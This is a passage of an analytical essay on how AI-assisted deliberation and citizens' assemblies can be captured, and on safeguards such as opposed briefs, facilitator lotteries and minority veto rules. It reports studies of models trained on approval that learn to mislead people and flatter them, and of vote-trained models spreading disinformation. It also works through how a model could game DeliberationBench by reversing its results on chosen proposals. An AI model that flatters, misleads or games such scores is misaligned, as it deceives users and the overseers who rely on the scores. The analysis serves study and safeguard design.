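Some developers would have AI systems do the deliberating as well. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which each user has an AI agent. The agent interviews the user, keeps a written record of their views, and can join deliberations without consulting them again. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the statements. The platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.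 Unlike the simulated participants in Leike's proposal, each agent represents a particular person, who can inspect and correct what it wrote.

Someone who wants to change the outcome now has to persuade the agents. An agent would not tire of reading 37 claims, and with the right tools it could check them all. But the agents' opinions are fairly similar. Low and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two opinions are as close as possible. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored records averaged 0.75, while the 33 opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.65. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied. A statement that appeals to one agent may therefore appeal to most of them, whereas 100 residents chosen by lot will have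 different weaknesses.

In most of Carro and colleagues' tests, AI judges also gained less than human judges from hearing both sides in a debate. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall may have been chance.

Users could catch an agent that someone had misled, but few check. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion, despite a weekly email that highlighted one of the agent's actions for review. Correcting the agent's record changes only what it does in future, so the user has to find and fix its earlier contributions one by one.

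The person who starts a deliberation on Habermolt has less control over the options than the road-charging council does, because any agent can add a statement. But she chooses the topic and can close the deliberation at any time. Since the platform recalculates the winner as agents and statements arrive, she could wait until her preferred statement was ahead and then close the deliberation. Low and colleagues do not report anyone doing this.

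They regard it as an open question whether delegated deliberation changes the views of the people it represents. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but most of the activity happens while users are absent. A persuasive argument could therefore change the group's conclusion while the people it is supposed to represent never hear the argument and keep their original opinions.

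## What happens when AI systems are built for or scored by deliberative approval

On Habermolt, AI agents write and rank the statements while their users do other things. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine leaves the final ranking to the people in the group, but they see only drafts that the system predicts they will like. DeliberationBench gives a chatbot a high score if it changes people's opinions in the same directions as past Deliberative Polls did. The Habermas Machine and DeliberationBench both rely on a proxy for deliberation, so they offer some evidence of how well such a proxy might work when AI systems are optimised for it.

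### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never spoke to each other. The machine worked like a mediator who meets each side of a dispute in private and then proposes terms that everyone might accept. Each question took about 15 minutes:

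1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements on the group's behalf.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A program combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, and keeps only the winner.
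5. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method again picks one.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system drafts revised versions in the same way, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The numbers of drafts come from Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The developers trained both models on people's approval. They trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings. When they removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election did most to raise endorsement, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic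 Deliberation?*

The machine therefore has considerable control over the agenda. It writes 64 drafts to obtain the four that members see, and members can criticise these but cannot put a statement of their own to the vote. The developers prevented exact duplicates but took no other special steps to make the drafts diverse. If no draft for the road-charging panel mentions the night-shift cleaners, a member has to raise them in a critique and hope that a revised version includes them.

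### What the experiments found

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen the mediators at random from among the group members, trained them and offered them a bonus for winning, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. A separate set of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

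Criticism improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original in about two-thirds of cases. To check that they were not just favouring whatever came last, the researchers had other groups compare revisions that used their critiques with statements that ignored them. Members ranked the revisions higher.

Opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with every member on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change when members only read each other's opinions. It rose in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that private mediation may cause the convergence whether the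 mediator is a human or a machine.

The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority opinions. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, measured from the wording of the texts, and this matched the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Even so, members' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

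The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for a virtual citizens' assembly of three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Participants heard no experts and received no briefing, so any change in their views came from the statements, from one another's opinions as the machine presented them, or from their own reflection.

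Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine had pushed opinion by leaning towards one side. They found no significant relationship between the lean of its statements and how groups' opinions moved. This is only mildly reassuring. The estimated effect was in the direction of some influence, although chance could easily explain it. The test also covered only which side the statements favoured, and a statement that favours neither side can still leave out a consideration that would have changed people's minds.

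In these experiments, people endorsed the machine's statements and their opinions converged. Nobody measured what members would have thought after learning more about the questions, so the results don't establish whether the groups came closer to their considered judgement.

### What else can win endorsement

A statement can win because it expresses common ground, but it can also win for other reasons, such as its length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and participants gave longer statements better ratings and rankings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length, so length explains only part of the machine's lead. But a developer who keeps training the system on these rankings will also train it to write longer statements.

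Another is an appeal to the majority. Suppose a group of five is choosing between two statements. Three members slightly prefer the first, which the other two find unacceptable, but all five could live with the second. Under the Schulze method, the first statement wins by three votes to two. Chooi and colleagues argue that such a rule is a poor way to find common ground, and propose one that guarantees minorities some influence. The weight of 0.36 for minority opinions is an average over many groups, and it does not protect the two people in this one.

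Errors in the predicted rankings can also help a statement win. Suppose predicted approval were a single score made up of merit and error, which follow the same bell curves as in the earlier example of briefing packs. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts would then be about 1.25 standard deviations above average in both merit and error. This selection is mild, and most of the drafts it rejects are probably worse. The danger grows if developers generate many more drafts or keep retraining the drafting model on its own successes.

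### Whether vague statements win

The most obvious way to please people who disagree is to be vague. All 100 members of the road-charging panel might endorse the statement "Any scheme must be fair to people who have no choice but to drive." The 40 opponents could read it as a reason to have no charge, and the others as a call for exemptions. The council could then cite unanimous support for whichever scheme it had already chosen.

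In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected to find that ambiguity helps statements win agreement in this way. They measure a statement's ambiguity by asking a range of people, or language models simulating them, what it implies for particular cases. Each rater says whether the statement permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and they average the two answers into a number between 0 and 1. If the mean across raters is *x*, the statement's ambiguity on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and its overall score is the average across cases.

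For example, raters might be asked whether a fair scheme could charge a cleaner whose only bus takes 90 minutes. If half say yes and half say no, *x* is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1. The ambiguity falls to 0.36 if nine out of ten say no, and to 0 if they all agree. A statement so empty that no rater can tell what it implies also scores 1, so the measure covers blandness as well as double meanings.

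Dong and colleagues applied the measure to the Habermas Machine's statements on eight topics, with about 70 statements on each. They looked only at groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent. The more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, but the share of members who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents. In four public consultations on the online platform Pol.is, Dong and colleagues also found no reliable tendency for ambiguous proposals to attract support from both main opinion groups.

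This counts against the idea that the machine succeeds because its statements are vague, but it is not conclusive. The raters were language models, and nobody checked them against people on these statements. Dong and colleagues did make that check on a set of university speech policies, and the correlation between the models' scores and people's was 0.48. The results are also correlations, and members saw only statements that had already won a simulated election. A vague draft might have needed some other strength to win, or a clear one might have won despite its weaknesses, so the relationship could be different among all 64 drafts.

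The voting method may also matter. When members rank statements, they place one they strongly agree with above one they only slightly agree with, which gives clear statements an advantage. If the council counted only how many members did not object, vague statements would be at much less of a disadvantage.

The developers, Tessler and colleagues, warn in their 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It would also be hard to check whether a statement really combined 1,000 opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages, so that people can inspect the statements at every level.

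This would make the process easier to follow, but it could also gradually remove minority views. If 30 per cent of residents hold an opinion and the organiser assigns seats at random, they will be outnumbered at about 85 of the 100 tables and have a majority at about five. Their opinion would have to get through three rounds that each select for endorsement.

### Consensus as a goal

Some critics object to the aim of the machine as well as its methods. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and whom it includes. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe points out that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named the machine, did not argue that deliberation should be organised to reach consensus.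 Habermas said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), which cites a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

The objection holds whichever reading of Habermas is correct. A panel that deliberates well may discover that its members disagree more deeply than they thought. They might begin by agreeing that road charges should be "fair", then realise that some of them mean equal prices and others mean lower prices for the poor. By the measure that Tessler and colleagues used, a panel that then split 60 to 40 would have done worse than one that never noticed the disagreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* similarly complains that the designers built the machine to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence that it had worked. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards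 Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the approach gives humans a secondary role.

In their 2026 paper, first presented at a workshop in April 2025, Tessler and colleagues describe a more modest goal, though they do not respond to Volpe by name. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement of common ground could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for its next meeting. They also say the machine should not produce binding policies and people should remain free to revise or reject its proposals.

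This is a good answer to the charge that the system must hide disagreement. But the developers trained it to maximise endorsement, so it would show members a statement that sets out a painful disagreement only if it predicted that they would rank it highly. They might well do that, since people often like to see their own side of an argument stated fairly. An experimenter could test this by adding one such statement to the four that each group ranks.

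### Strategic participants

The machine also depends on members writing what they really think. Suppose a member of the road-charging panel prefers a charge per mile and could accept a flat charge, but writes that a flat charge would be indefensible. The machine then predicts that she would rank every draft in favour of a flat charge near the bottom. In an evenly divided group, this could eliminate those drafts before anyone sees them, and the other members would have no way to bring back one they would have liked.

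An earlier version of the system combined estimates of how strongly each member liked each statement, which may give members a reason to exaggerate. With rankings, she gains nothing by exaggerating how much she hates the flat charge. She can still misreport the order of her preferences, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that changing the voting rule cannot fully remove the incentive to do so.

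Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants could skew the system's statements by misrepresenting their opinions. They think the system is too complex to predict the effects easily, but that repeat users might learn to manipulate it. They call for researchers to attack the system deliberately, look for ways to detect insincere opinions, and perhaps design the voting stage assuming that some members are strategic. They also ask whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions were at stake. Participants in the published experiments had little reason to be insincere, because nothing depended on the outcome.

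### Scoring chatbots against Deliberative Polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to tell good influence from bad when people disagree about the right answer. It proposes comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a process many people consider legitimate. The paper uses 65 policy proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, climate or elections, and about half came from a forum Meta had commissioned on how chatbots should behave.

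They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average.

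For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no significant association among the people who had talked about travel. But that group was only a third as large, so its results were noisier, and the association may not differ reliably between the groups even though it was significant in only one.

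The AI conversations did not reproduce one effect of the original polls on American policy, which had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the conversations, the gap was almost unchanged. The spread of individual opinions increased slightly, whereas it had narrowed in the polls, but the increase was not significantly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear more than an opponent in a discussion group would have, but their data do not confirm this.

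The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others. How much people enjoyed a conversation was therefore a poor guide to how it influenced them. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than most of the other models and found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects", meaning that they are good for people's understanding. This goes further than their results, which show that the average changes from the chatbots and from the polls tended to point the same way. To infer that the chatbots' influence was good, one must also assume that the polls moved people mainly through information, reflection and discussion, and that the chatbots did something similar. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state the assumption about the polls openly in a blog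 post about the benchmark, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They also accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. The benchmark is better suited to identifying possible problems, since a model that consistently moved people in the opposite direction to the polls would deserve investigation.

### How a high score could hide a reversal

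Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for DeliberationBench, and a simple calculation supports them. For each proposal, let *p* be the change in a poll and *m* the change that a model produces. One natural score is the uncentred correlation, which is the sum of *pm* over all proposals divided by √(sum of *p*² × sum of *m*²). It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose all the changes are the same size, and a model matches the polls on 60 proposals but moves people the opposite way on the other five. Each match adds one to the top of the fraction and each reversal subtracts one, so the score is 55/65, or 0.85. The model could therefore get a score that most people would consider very good while reversing the results on the five proposals that matter most to the company that made it, such as rules for the company's own chatbots.

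| The model's influence | Score |
|---|---|
| Matches the polls on all 65 proposals | 1.00 |
| Matches on 60, reverses 5 | 0.85 |
| Matches on 60, reverses 5 on which the polls moved opinion half as far | 0.96 |
| Matches on all 65, but moves people three times as far | 1.00 |

The third row shows that reversals lower the score least where the polls changed opinion least. The fourth row is a concern because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the changes, so a far more persuasive model could have a perfect score while moving people much further than a weekend of deliberation did.

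Measurement error would make the reversals harder to spot, since only about 43 people in the experiment discussed each topic with each model. If the chance error in measuring each change were typically as large as the change itself, an honest model would score about 0.71 on average and the model with five reversals about 0.60. If the errors were also independent, the model with the reversals would score higher in roughly one comparison out of ten, and the usual gap would be too small to be statistically significant. To detect the reversals, an auditor would need to know which five proposals to examine separately.

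Nobody has reported a model that games the benchmark this way, and the calculation shows only that the score would permit it. But pressure to game the score could arise even if nobody treats it as a formal target. Kroner Dale and colleagues would like developers to publish the score when they release a model. They also plan to replace most of the human participants with simulated users, and to run an experiment with people only when the simulated results look unusual. A developer could then test thousands of versions of a model against similar simulated users and release the one with the best score. That version's results would be unlikely to look unusual, so it would probably not be tested with people.

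### The polls' briefings carry over into the score

Any slant in the original polls also carries over into the benchmark. Suppose a past poll on road charging used a briefing that left out what the flat charge would cost night-shift workers, and support for the charge rose by ten points. A chatbot that tells people about this cost may reduce their support, and it will then score worse than one that leaves the cost out. An organiser who influenced a single poll would therefore also influence every model that developers judge by it.

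Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts had to choose what went into the briefings, and that nobody can make that choice neutrally. They also note that a chatbot might sometimes influence people for the better by departing from the polls, and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. Until those polls take place, a model that uses newer evidence could score worse than one that repeats the arguments of 2019.

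The Meta forum shows how an interested party could influence the standard. Meta commissioned the deliberation that supplied about half of the proposals, and the researchers tested six models, including one of Meta's. There is no sign that the company slanted the forum to help its models, and the six models did not differ significantly in their effects. But if a benchmark like this became a condition for releasing a model, AI companies would have a strong reason to sponsor the polls it draws on.

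### Training on human approval

Evidence that people can approve of incorrect answers is stronger for tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

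In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Small user tests before the release had suggested that people liked the new version. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the update changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

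Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments on personal disputes that help explain why such ratings mislead. People rated flattering AI responses higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again, even though these responses left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. A model trained on those ratings would probably become more flattering, though the researchers did not test this.

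*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, comes closest to the case of a system that tests its messages on a simulated panel. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences. In a mock election, training for votes raised vote share by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Language models simulated the voters and checked for disinformation, so the figures may not hold for people.

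Real audiences might offer little more protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

No published study appears to have trained a system on the approval of a real mini-public and then checked whether the members' conclusions became worse. These results and the theory of Goodhart's law suggest that they would, but this is an inference. It is reasonable where members cannot check what they read, but weaker where they have rival experts and several weekends. The Habermas Machine would be a good system to test this on. Researchers could have it choose its statements from one draft, from 16 and from 1,000, and ask members how much they endorse the winners. They could then let members question critics of each statement and ask them again a month later. If the first rating kept rising with the number of drafts while the second stopped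 rising or fell, this would suggest that members lose the extra endorsement once they reflect on the statements.

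## Which procedural safeguards resist capture

A developer has little reason to test whether its own system misleads people, and a council has little reason to search its own briefing for slant. Safeguards against capture therefore take some choices away from the organiser or let someone else check them. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, does both by splitting the organiser's job among several bodies.

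### The Ostbelgien model

The region's parliament created its permanent citizens' dialogue in February 2019. A Citizens' Council chooses each subject and writes the question, which needs a two-thirds majority. Its 24 members come from a lottery among people who have already served on an assembly. They serve for 18 months, and eight leave every six months. The Council also appoints the experts and facilitators. A separate Citizens' Assembly of 25 to 50 residents, chosen by lot for each question, then deliberates and makes recommendations. A small Permanent Secretariat of civil servants handles money and logistics, and the Council monitors it.

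Parliament must discuss the recommendations with assembly members, give specific public reasons for rejecting any of them, and report to the Council on progress every year. It does not have to adopt them, because the Belgian constitution leaves lawmaking to parliament and the government.

On paper, then, neither the politicians who receive the answer nor the people who give it write the question. The voting rules also make it hard for a faction to push a proposal through. Without a consensus, a recommendation needs four-fifths of the votes, or 40 if all 50 members of an assembly vote. But 11 members can then block it, compared with 25 under simple majority rule, so a lobby that wanted to keep things as they are would prefer the Ostbelgien rule.

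For *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, Nino Junius interviewed 17 people between March and May 2023: two designers of the model, four Council members, ten assembly members and an employee of the parliamentary administration. Junius sorted the possible routes to capture by whether they arise before, during or after deliberation.

| Stage | Possible route to capture | Arrangement on paper | Practice that interviewees described |
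|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The question | The Council decides | The Council often follows the Secretariat |
| During | Experts | The Council appoints them | The Secretariat draws up a list, which the Council had always accepted |
| During | Facilitator | The Council appoints one | A single private consultant runs the assembly |
| During | Members with outside interests | The Council can ask parliament to exclude them | Nobody had used this power |
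| After | Selective adoption | Parliament must justify rejections | Members largely trust politicians to choose |
| After | Implementation | The Council follows it up | The Council handed this task to the Secretariat |

The Secretariat had gained much of the Council's power without seeking it. Council members met once a month for a small stipend, and some found it overwhelming to make important decisions in an unfamiliar setting. Members liked the Secretariat and praised it for consulting them. One said the Council would find it very difficult to discover if the Secretariat manipulated the choice of experts. An employee of the administration admitted to discomfort at "how much subtle power we hold" and was glad to answer to parliament as well as to the Council.

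The best evidence that the bodies can check each other is the replacement of a facilitator. Assembly members and academics observing the process complained that he steered too much. The Secretariat called a meeting to hear all sides, and he was gone soon afterwards. Junius concludes that separating powers can significantly reduce the threat of capture. The incident supports this for steering that people in the room can see, but less so for a shortlist of experts that leaves out a point of view, since members would see nothing to complain about. Even in the facilitator's case, interviewees thought he had simply been a poor match for the group.

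Limited media coverage further weakens the model. Journalists reported on the design when it was new but paid little attention to what the assemblies recommended. Parliament risks little by giving a poor reason for rejecting a proposal if few people will read that reason. Many assembly members were also too tired to return for the meetings with parliament, so a small group, mostly older and highly educated men, represented all the members.

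Junius studied how people perceived the threats rather than measuring whether anyone had captured the process, because a faction's gain from a policy does not prove that the faction caused it. Some interviewees had never considered capture before the interview, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The interviewees were also a convenience sample from one unusual case.

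### More bodies or narrower tasks

Some advocates of choosing officials by lot (sortition) would divide the work further. *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) takes ancient Athens as its model. There, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot prepared the agenda, and from the end of the fifth century BCE separate panels of 1,001 had to approve new laws.

In his scheme, an Agenda Council might decide that the state should deal with congestion. Panels of about a dozen volunteers would each draft a law, and a Review Panel of perhaps 150 people, serving for three years, would hear witnesses and combine the drafts into one bill. A Policy Jury of at least 400 would hear the arguments for and against the bill, then vote by secret ballot without discussion. A Rules Council would set the procedures without knowing which future bills those procedures might help, and an Oversight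 Council would hire and fire staff and rule on complaints about biased presentations.

A lobby would have to influence several of these bodies to be sure of getting its way. The Review Panel could still make the jury a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is how an organiser could get a road charge nearly twice as high as the middle member wanted. Letting the jury choose between rival bills would limit this. The ban on discussion protects jurors from group pressure, but it also stops them from correcting a slanted presentation by comparing what they know.

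Nobody has tested the whole scheme. Experience in Ostbelgien suggests that six bodies of newcomers might all come to depend on the same staff. Bouricius anticipates this problem, so he makes supervising staff the Oversight Council's only task. He thinks a single city could manage with one such council.

Bagg proposes using juries of randomly chosen citizens for oversight. They would depend less on staff because they could settle a narrow question, such as whether officials had favoured a camera supplier, in days or a few weeks. Openly partisan advocates would present each side, so nobody could pass off a private interest as neutral advice. The city could also convene a jury automatically for every contract above a certain value, so that officials could not keep an embarrassing contract from being reviewed.

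Randomly selected jurors have no political career to protect, nobody can stack the jury through appointments, and jurors are less likely to share the assumptions of the officials they are judging. A company could still bribe jurors, but Bagg thinks bribes are easier to police than hints about a future job. He worries most that another body with a veto would obstruct useful reforms. He supports his argument with historical examples but reports no trial of such a jury. These juries also would not help a city find out what its residents want, which it needs to know when considering a road charge.

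### Amendments, witnesses and opposed briefs

When a panel has to design a road charge, the power to change the question and call its own witnesses makes it harder for the organiser to keep options or evidence from members. In Ali and colleagues' models, the agenda setter's success depended on nobody else being able to make proposals.

The closest evidence comes from the British and French climate assemblies. British members could add proposals only after the last evidence session, while French members could add them earlier. This suggests that the right to amend is most useful in the first weekend or two, when the panel can still hear evidence on its additions.

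The number of members needed to use the right also matters. If one resident in 20 works night shifts, a random panel of 100 would include at least one night-shift worker more than 99 per cent of the time, but a table of seven would include one only about 30 per cent of the time. If calling a witness takes a majority of the panel, the five or so night-shift workers need about 46 allies. If it takes ten signatures, they need about five allies. The lower threshold could take up more time, because ten groups of ten could each call a witness, and at an hour each the witnesses would use a quarter of a 40-hour programme.

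An organiser could evade the right by claiming that no suitable witness was free, or by finding a poor one. Members would struggle to tell this from a real difficulty in finding witnesses. The administration in Ostbelgien struggled to find experts, and mostly invited people from Germany who had no stake in the region. Members can also misuse the right, as a few confident people may have done when the French convention dropped its session on the carbon tax.

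Opposed briefs are meant to counter selective information. Two rival teams each write part of the briefing kit, whereas Fishkin's vetting committees agree on a single document. The evidence for opposed briefs is encouraging but indirect. Druckman and Nelson found that a framing effect disappeared when people who had read opposing articles talked to each other, but they did not test a panel in which everyone reads both sides.

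As with those committees, the organiser can still choose which sides to represent. One side may also have more money or a more appealing speaker. Bouricius considers having the same staff present both cases. This would even out differences in charm and status, but the staff could favour one side. Equal budgets and a third brief, written by whichever group the members think is missing, would help more. These measures would add to the cost and to a reading list that may already be 200 pages long.

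### Facilitators and published records

Assigning facilitators to tables by lot stops the organiser from sending the most persuasive one to the undecided members. It also lets researchers estimate how much facilitators matter, as they did in São Tomé. For this, each facilitator has to lead several tables, because otherwise their influence can't be separated from the views of the people who happened to sit at their table. Reshuffling the tables every weekend would be enough, and it takes little effort. An Ostbelgien assembly has only one facilitator, so this comparison isn't possible there.

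The organiser could get around this check by giving every facilitator the same slanted training. The check fails completely when one AI system runs all the tables. A panel could then use two systems, or two sets of instructions written by different people, and assign them to tables at random, but this would not reveal a slant common to both.

Published records make it harder to rewrite a panel's conclusions or hide how the organiser reached her decisions. Demski and colleagues could trace an expert's phrase into the British assembly's final report only because the slides and the report were both public. For AI-written summaries, Zaghouani proposes a record that links every clause to the contributions behind it. Because similar wording does not prove that a contribution influenced a clause, the system would also test for influence by removing the contribution and generating the clause again.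 If the clause hardly changed, the contribution probably had little influence on it.

Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, with three challenges each per round and up to two more for people from under-represented groups. The design is untested, and it would not explain omissions very well, since a missing clause has no sources to inspect. Zaghouani does include a separate measure that penalises a summary for leaving out important criticisms. Whoever decides how heavily to weigh that penalty against endorsement could steer the summary, so he wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree limits on the weights beforehand.

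Too much publicity can make capture easier, because it removes the protection of a secret ballot. The record should therefore cover the organiser's choices in detail and protect the members' privacy. For the road-charging panel, it would include:

- every draft of the question and the kit, with objections to them
- the experts whom the organiser considered and rejected
- the instructions given to facilitators and AI systems
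- the results of any tests on trial audiences, including versions that the organiser discarded

An organiser who tested a thousand briefings could still list only one of them. Independent observers with access to her systems might notice, but a reader of the final record would not. Ostbelgien's experience also suggests that publication alone achieves little. Somebody, perhaps a local newspaper or a university, needs the time and money to read what the organiser publishes.

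### Slower and opposed AI advisers

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments provide unusually direct evidence for limiting AI advisers to human speed and message length. Under those limits, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters. Such rules have precedents. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, report that some online deliberation platforms limit how often people can comment, to stop the most active users from dominating.

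The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after about 16 hours of preparation, so it would probably out-argue a hospital cleaner who had never spoken in public. A speed limit also doesn't cap the total number of claims. At the restricted rate of about 12 checkable claims in 14 minutes, an adviser could make more than 300 in a six-hour day. An organiser could evade the limit by adding advisers or by giving each member a private one. The rule would therefore have to cover the whole event and all the systems that serve one interest.

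Limits hinder members who want the information. A 92-second delay doesn't help someone who asks an AI to translate the kit or list every bus route affected by a charge. Exempting translation and simple look-ups would make sense, but an organiser could then try to slip advocacy into the exempt answers.

A second AI adviser arguing the other side can catch errors that members would miss, as Carro and colleagues' debate experiment suggested. But Beth Barnes, who had tested debate rules with people standing in for AI systems, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a win is good evidence only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms.

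To make it harder to win with bad arguments, Barnes suggested letting the judge question a saved copy of a debater from earlier in the exchange. The copy would not know what the debater had said since and might contradict it. She also suggested having monitors watch for dubious persuasive tactics. She was not confident that these measures would be enough, and she noted that debate handles knowledge based on patterns in training data badly. If an adviser predicts that the road charge will fail because similar patterns in its training data ended in failure, its opponent has no practical way to check every case.

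An organiser could evade the safeguard by picking two systems with the same blind spot, or by choosing the positions they argue for. As with Christiano's proposed shield against manipulation, members would need at least one adviser that the organiser did not choose. They would also have to spend time reading two cases. On questions of value, there may be no agreed way to tell which adviser is right.

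### Voting rules that protect minorities

When an AI system writes several drafts of the panel's statement, the rule for choosing among them can let a majority ignore everyone else. Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core. A group can veto a statement if its share of the panel, plus the share of drafts that all its members prefer to that statement, is more than 100 per cent. A group with 40 per cent of the members can therefore veto a statement if they all prefer more than 60 per cent of the drafts to it.

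Suppose 60 members of the road-charging panel want the statement to endorse a charge, and 40 want it to record the disagreement neutrally. A system writes 100 drafts. Each side prefers every draft of its own kind to every draft of the other kind.

| Pool of drafts | Can the 40 veto every endorsement? | Can the 60 veto every neutral draft? | Result under the veto rule | Result under the Schulze method |
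|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 neutral, 30 endorsing a charge | Yes, 40 + 70 = 110 | No, 60 + 30 = 90 | Neutral | Endorses a charge |
| 50 neutral, 50 endorsing a charge | No, 40 + 50 = 90 | Yes, 60 + 50 = 110 | Endorses a charge | Endorses a charge |

The guarantee protects the minority in the first row, which the Habermas Machine's voting rule would have overridden. But whoever controls the drafting system can remove that protection, without changing anyone's mind, by having it write 20 more endorsements instead of neutral drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

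The Schulze method is less vulnerable to padding, since adding exact copies of a draft does not change which position wins. Chooi and colleagues object that if a system writes 99 neutral summaries that members regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insulting one wins even if only a slight majority prefers it. They also point out that the protection covers only exact copies, so an organiser can easily get around it by varying the wording. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on whether the majority or the people who supply the drafts pose the greater risk to a panel.

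The evidence for the veto rule consists of proofs and simulations. In the simulations, where ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell far short of the guarantee. When the pool of statements is very large, a sample of drafts is enough to meet the guarantee approximately, but halving the permitted error requires about four times as many drafts and questions to voters. Nobody has yet shown that real groups would find the resulting statements fairer.

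### Parallel panels

All the safeguards so far restrict or expose a particular choice. A city could instead convene several panels under different organisers and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Luigi Bobbio, an advocate of deliberative democracy, suggested holding two juries on the same topic, one of activists and one chosen by lot. Comparing them would test how the choice of participants affects the conclusion. To test the organiser's effect, the city would have to recruit all the participants together and assign them to the organisers at random.

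The difficulty is the number of people. Suppose support for a charge is around 50 per cent, and the city wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two organisers. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference. For people who answer independently, the number needed under each organiser is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392.

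People who talk to each other do not answer independently. If they sit in groups of ten and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, the number of participants needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

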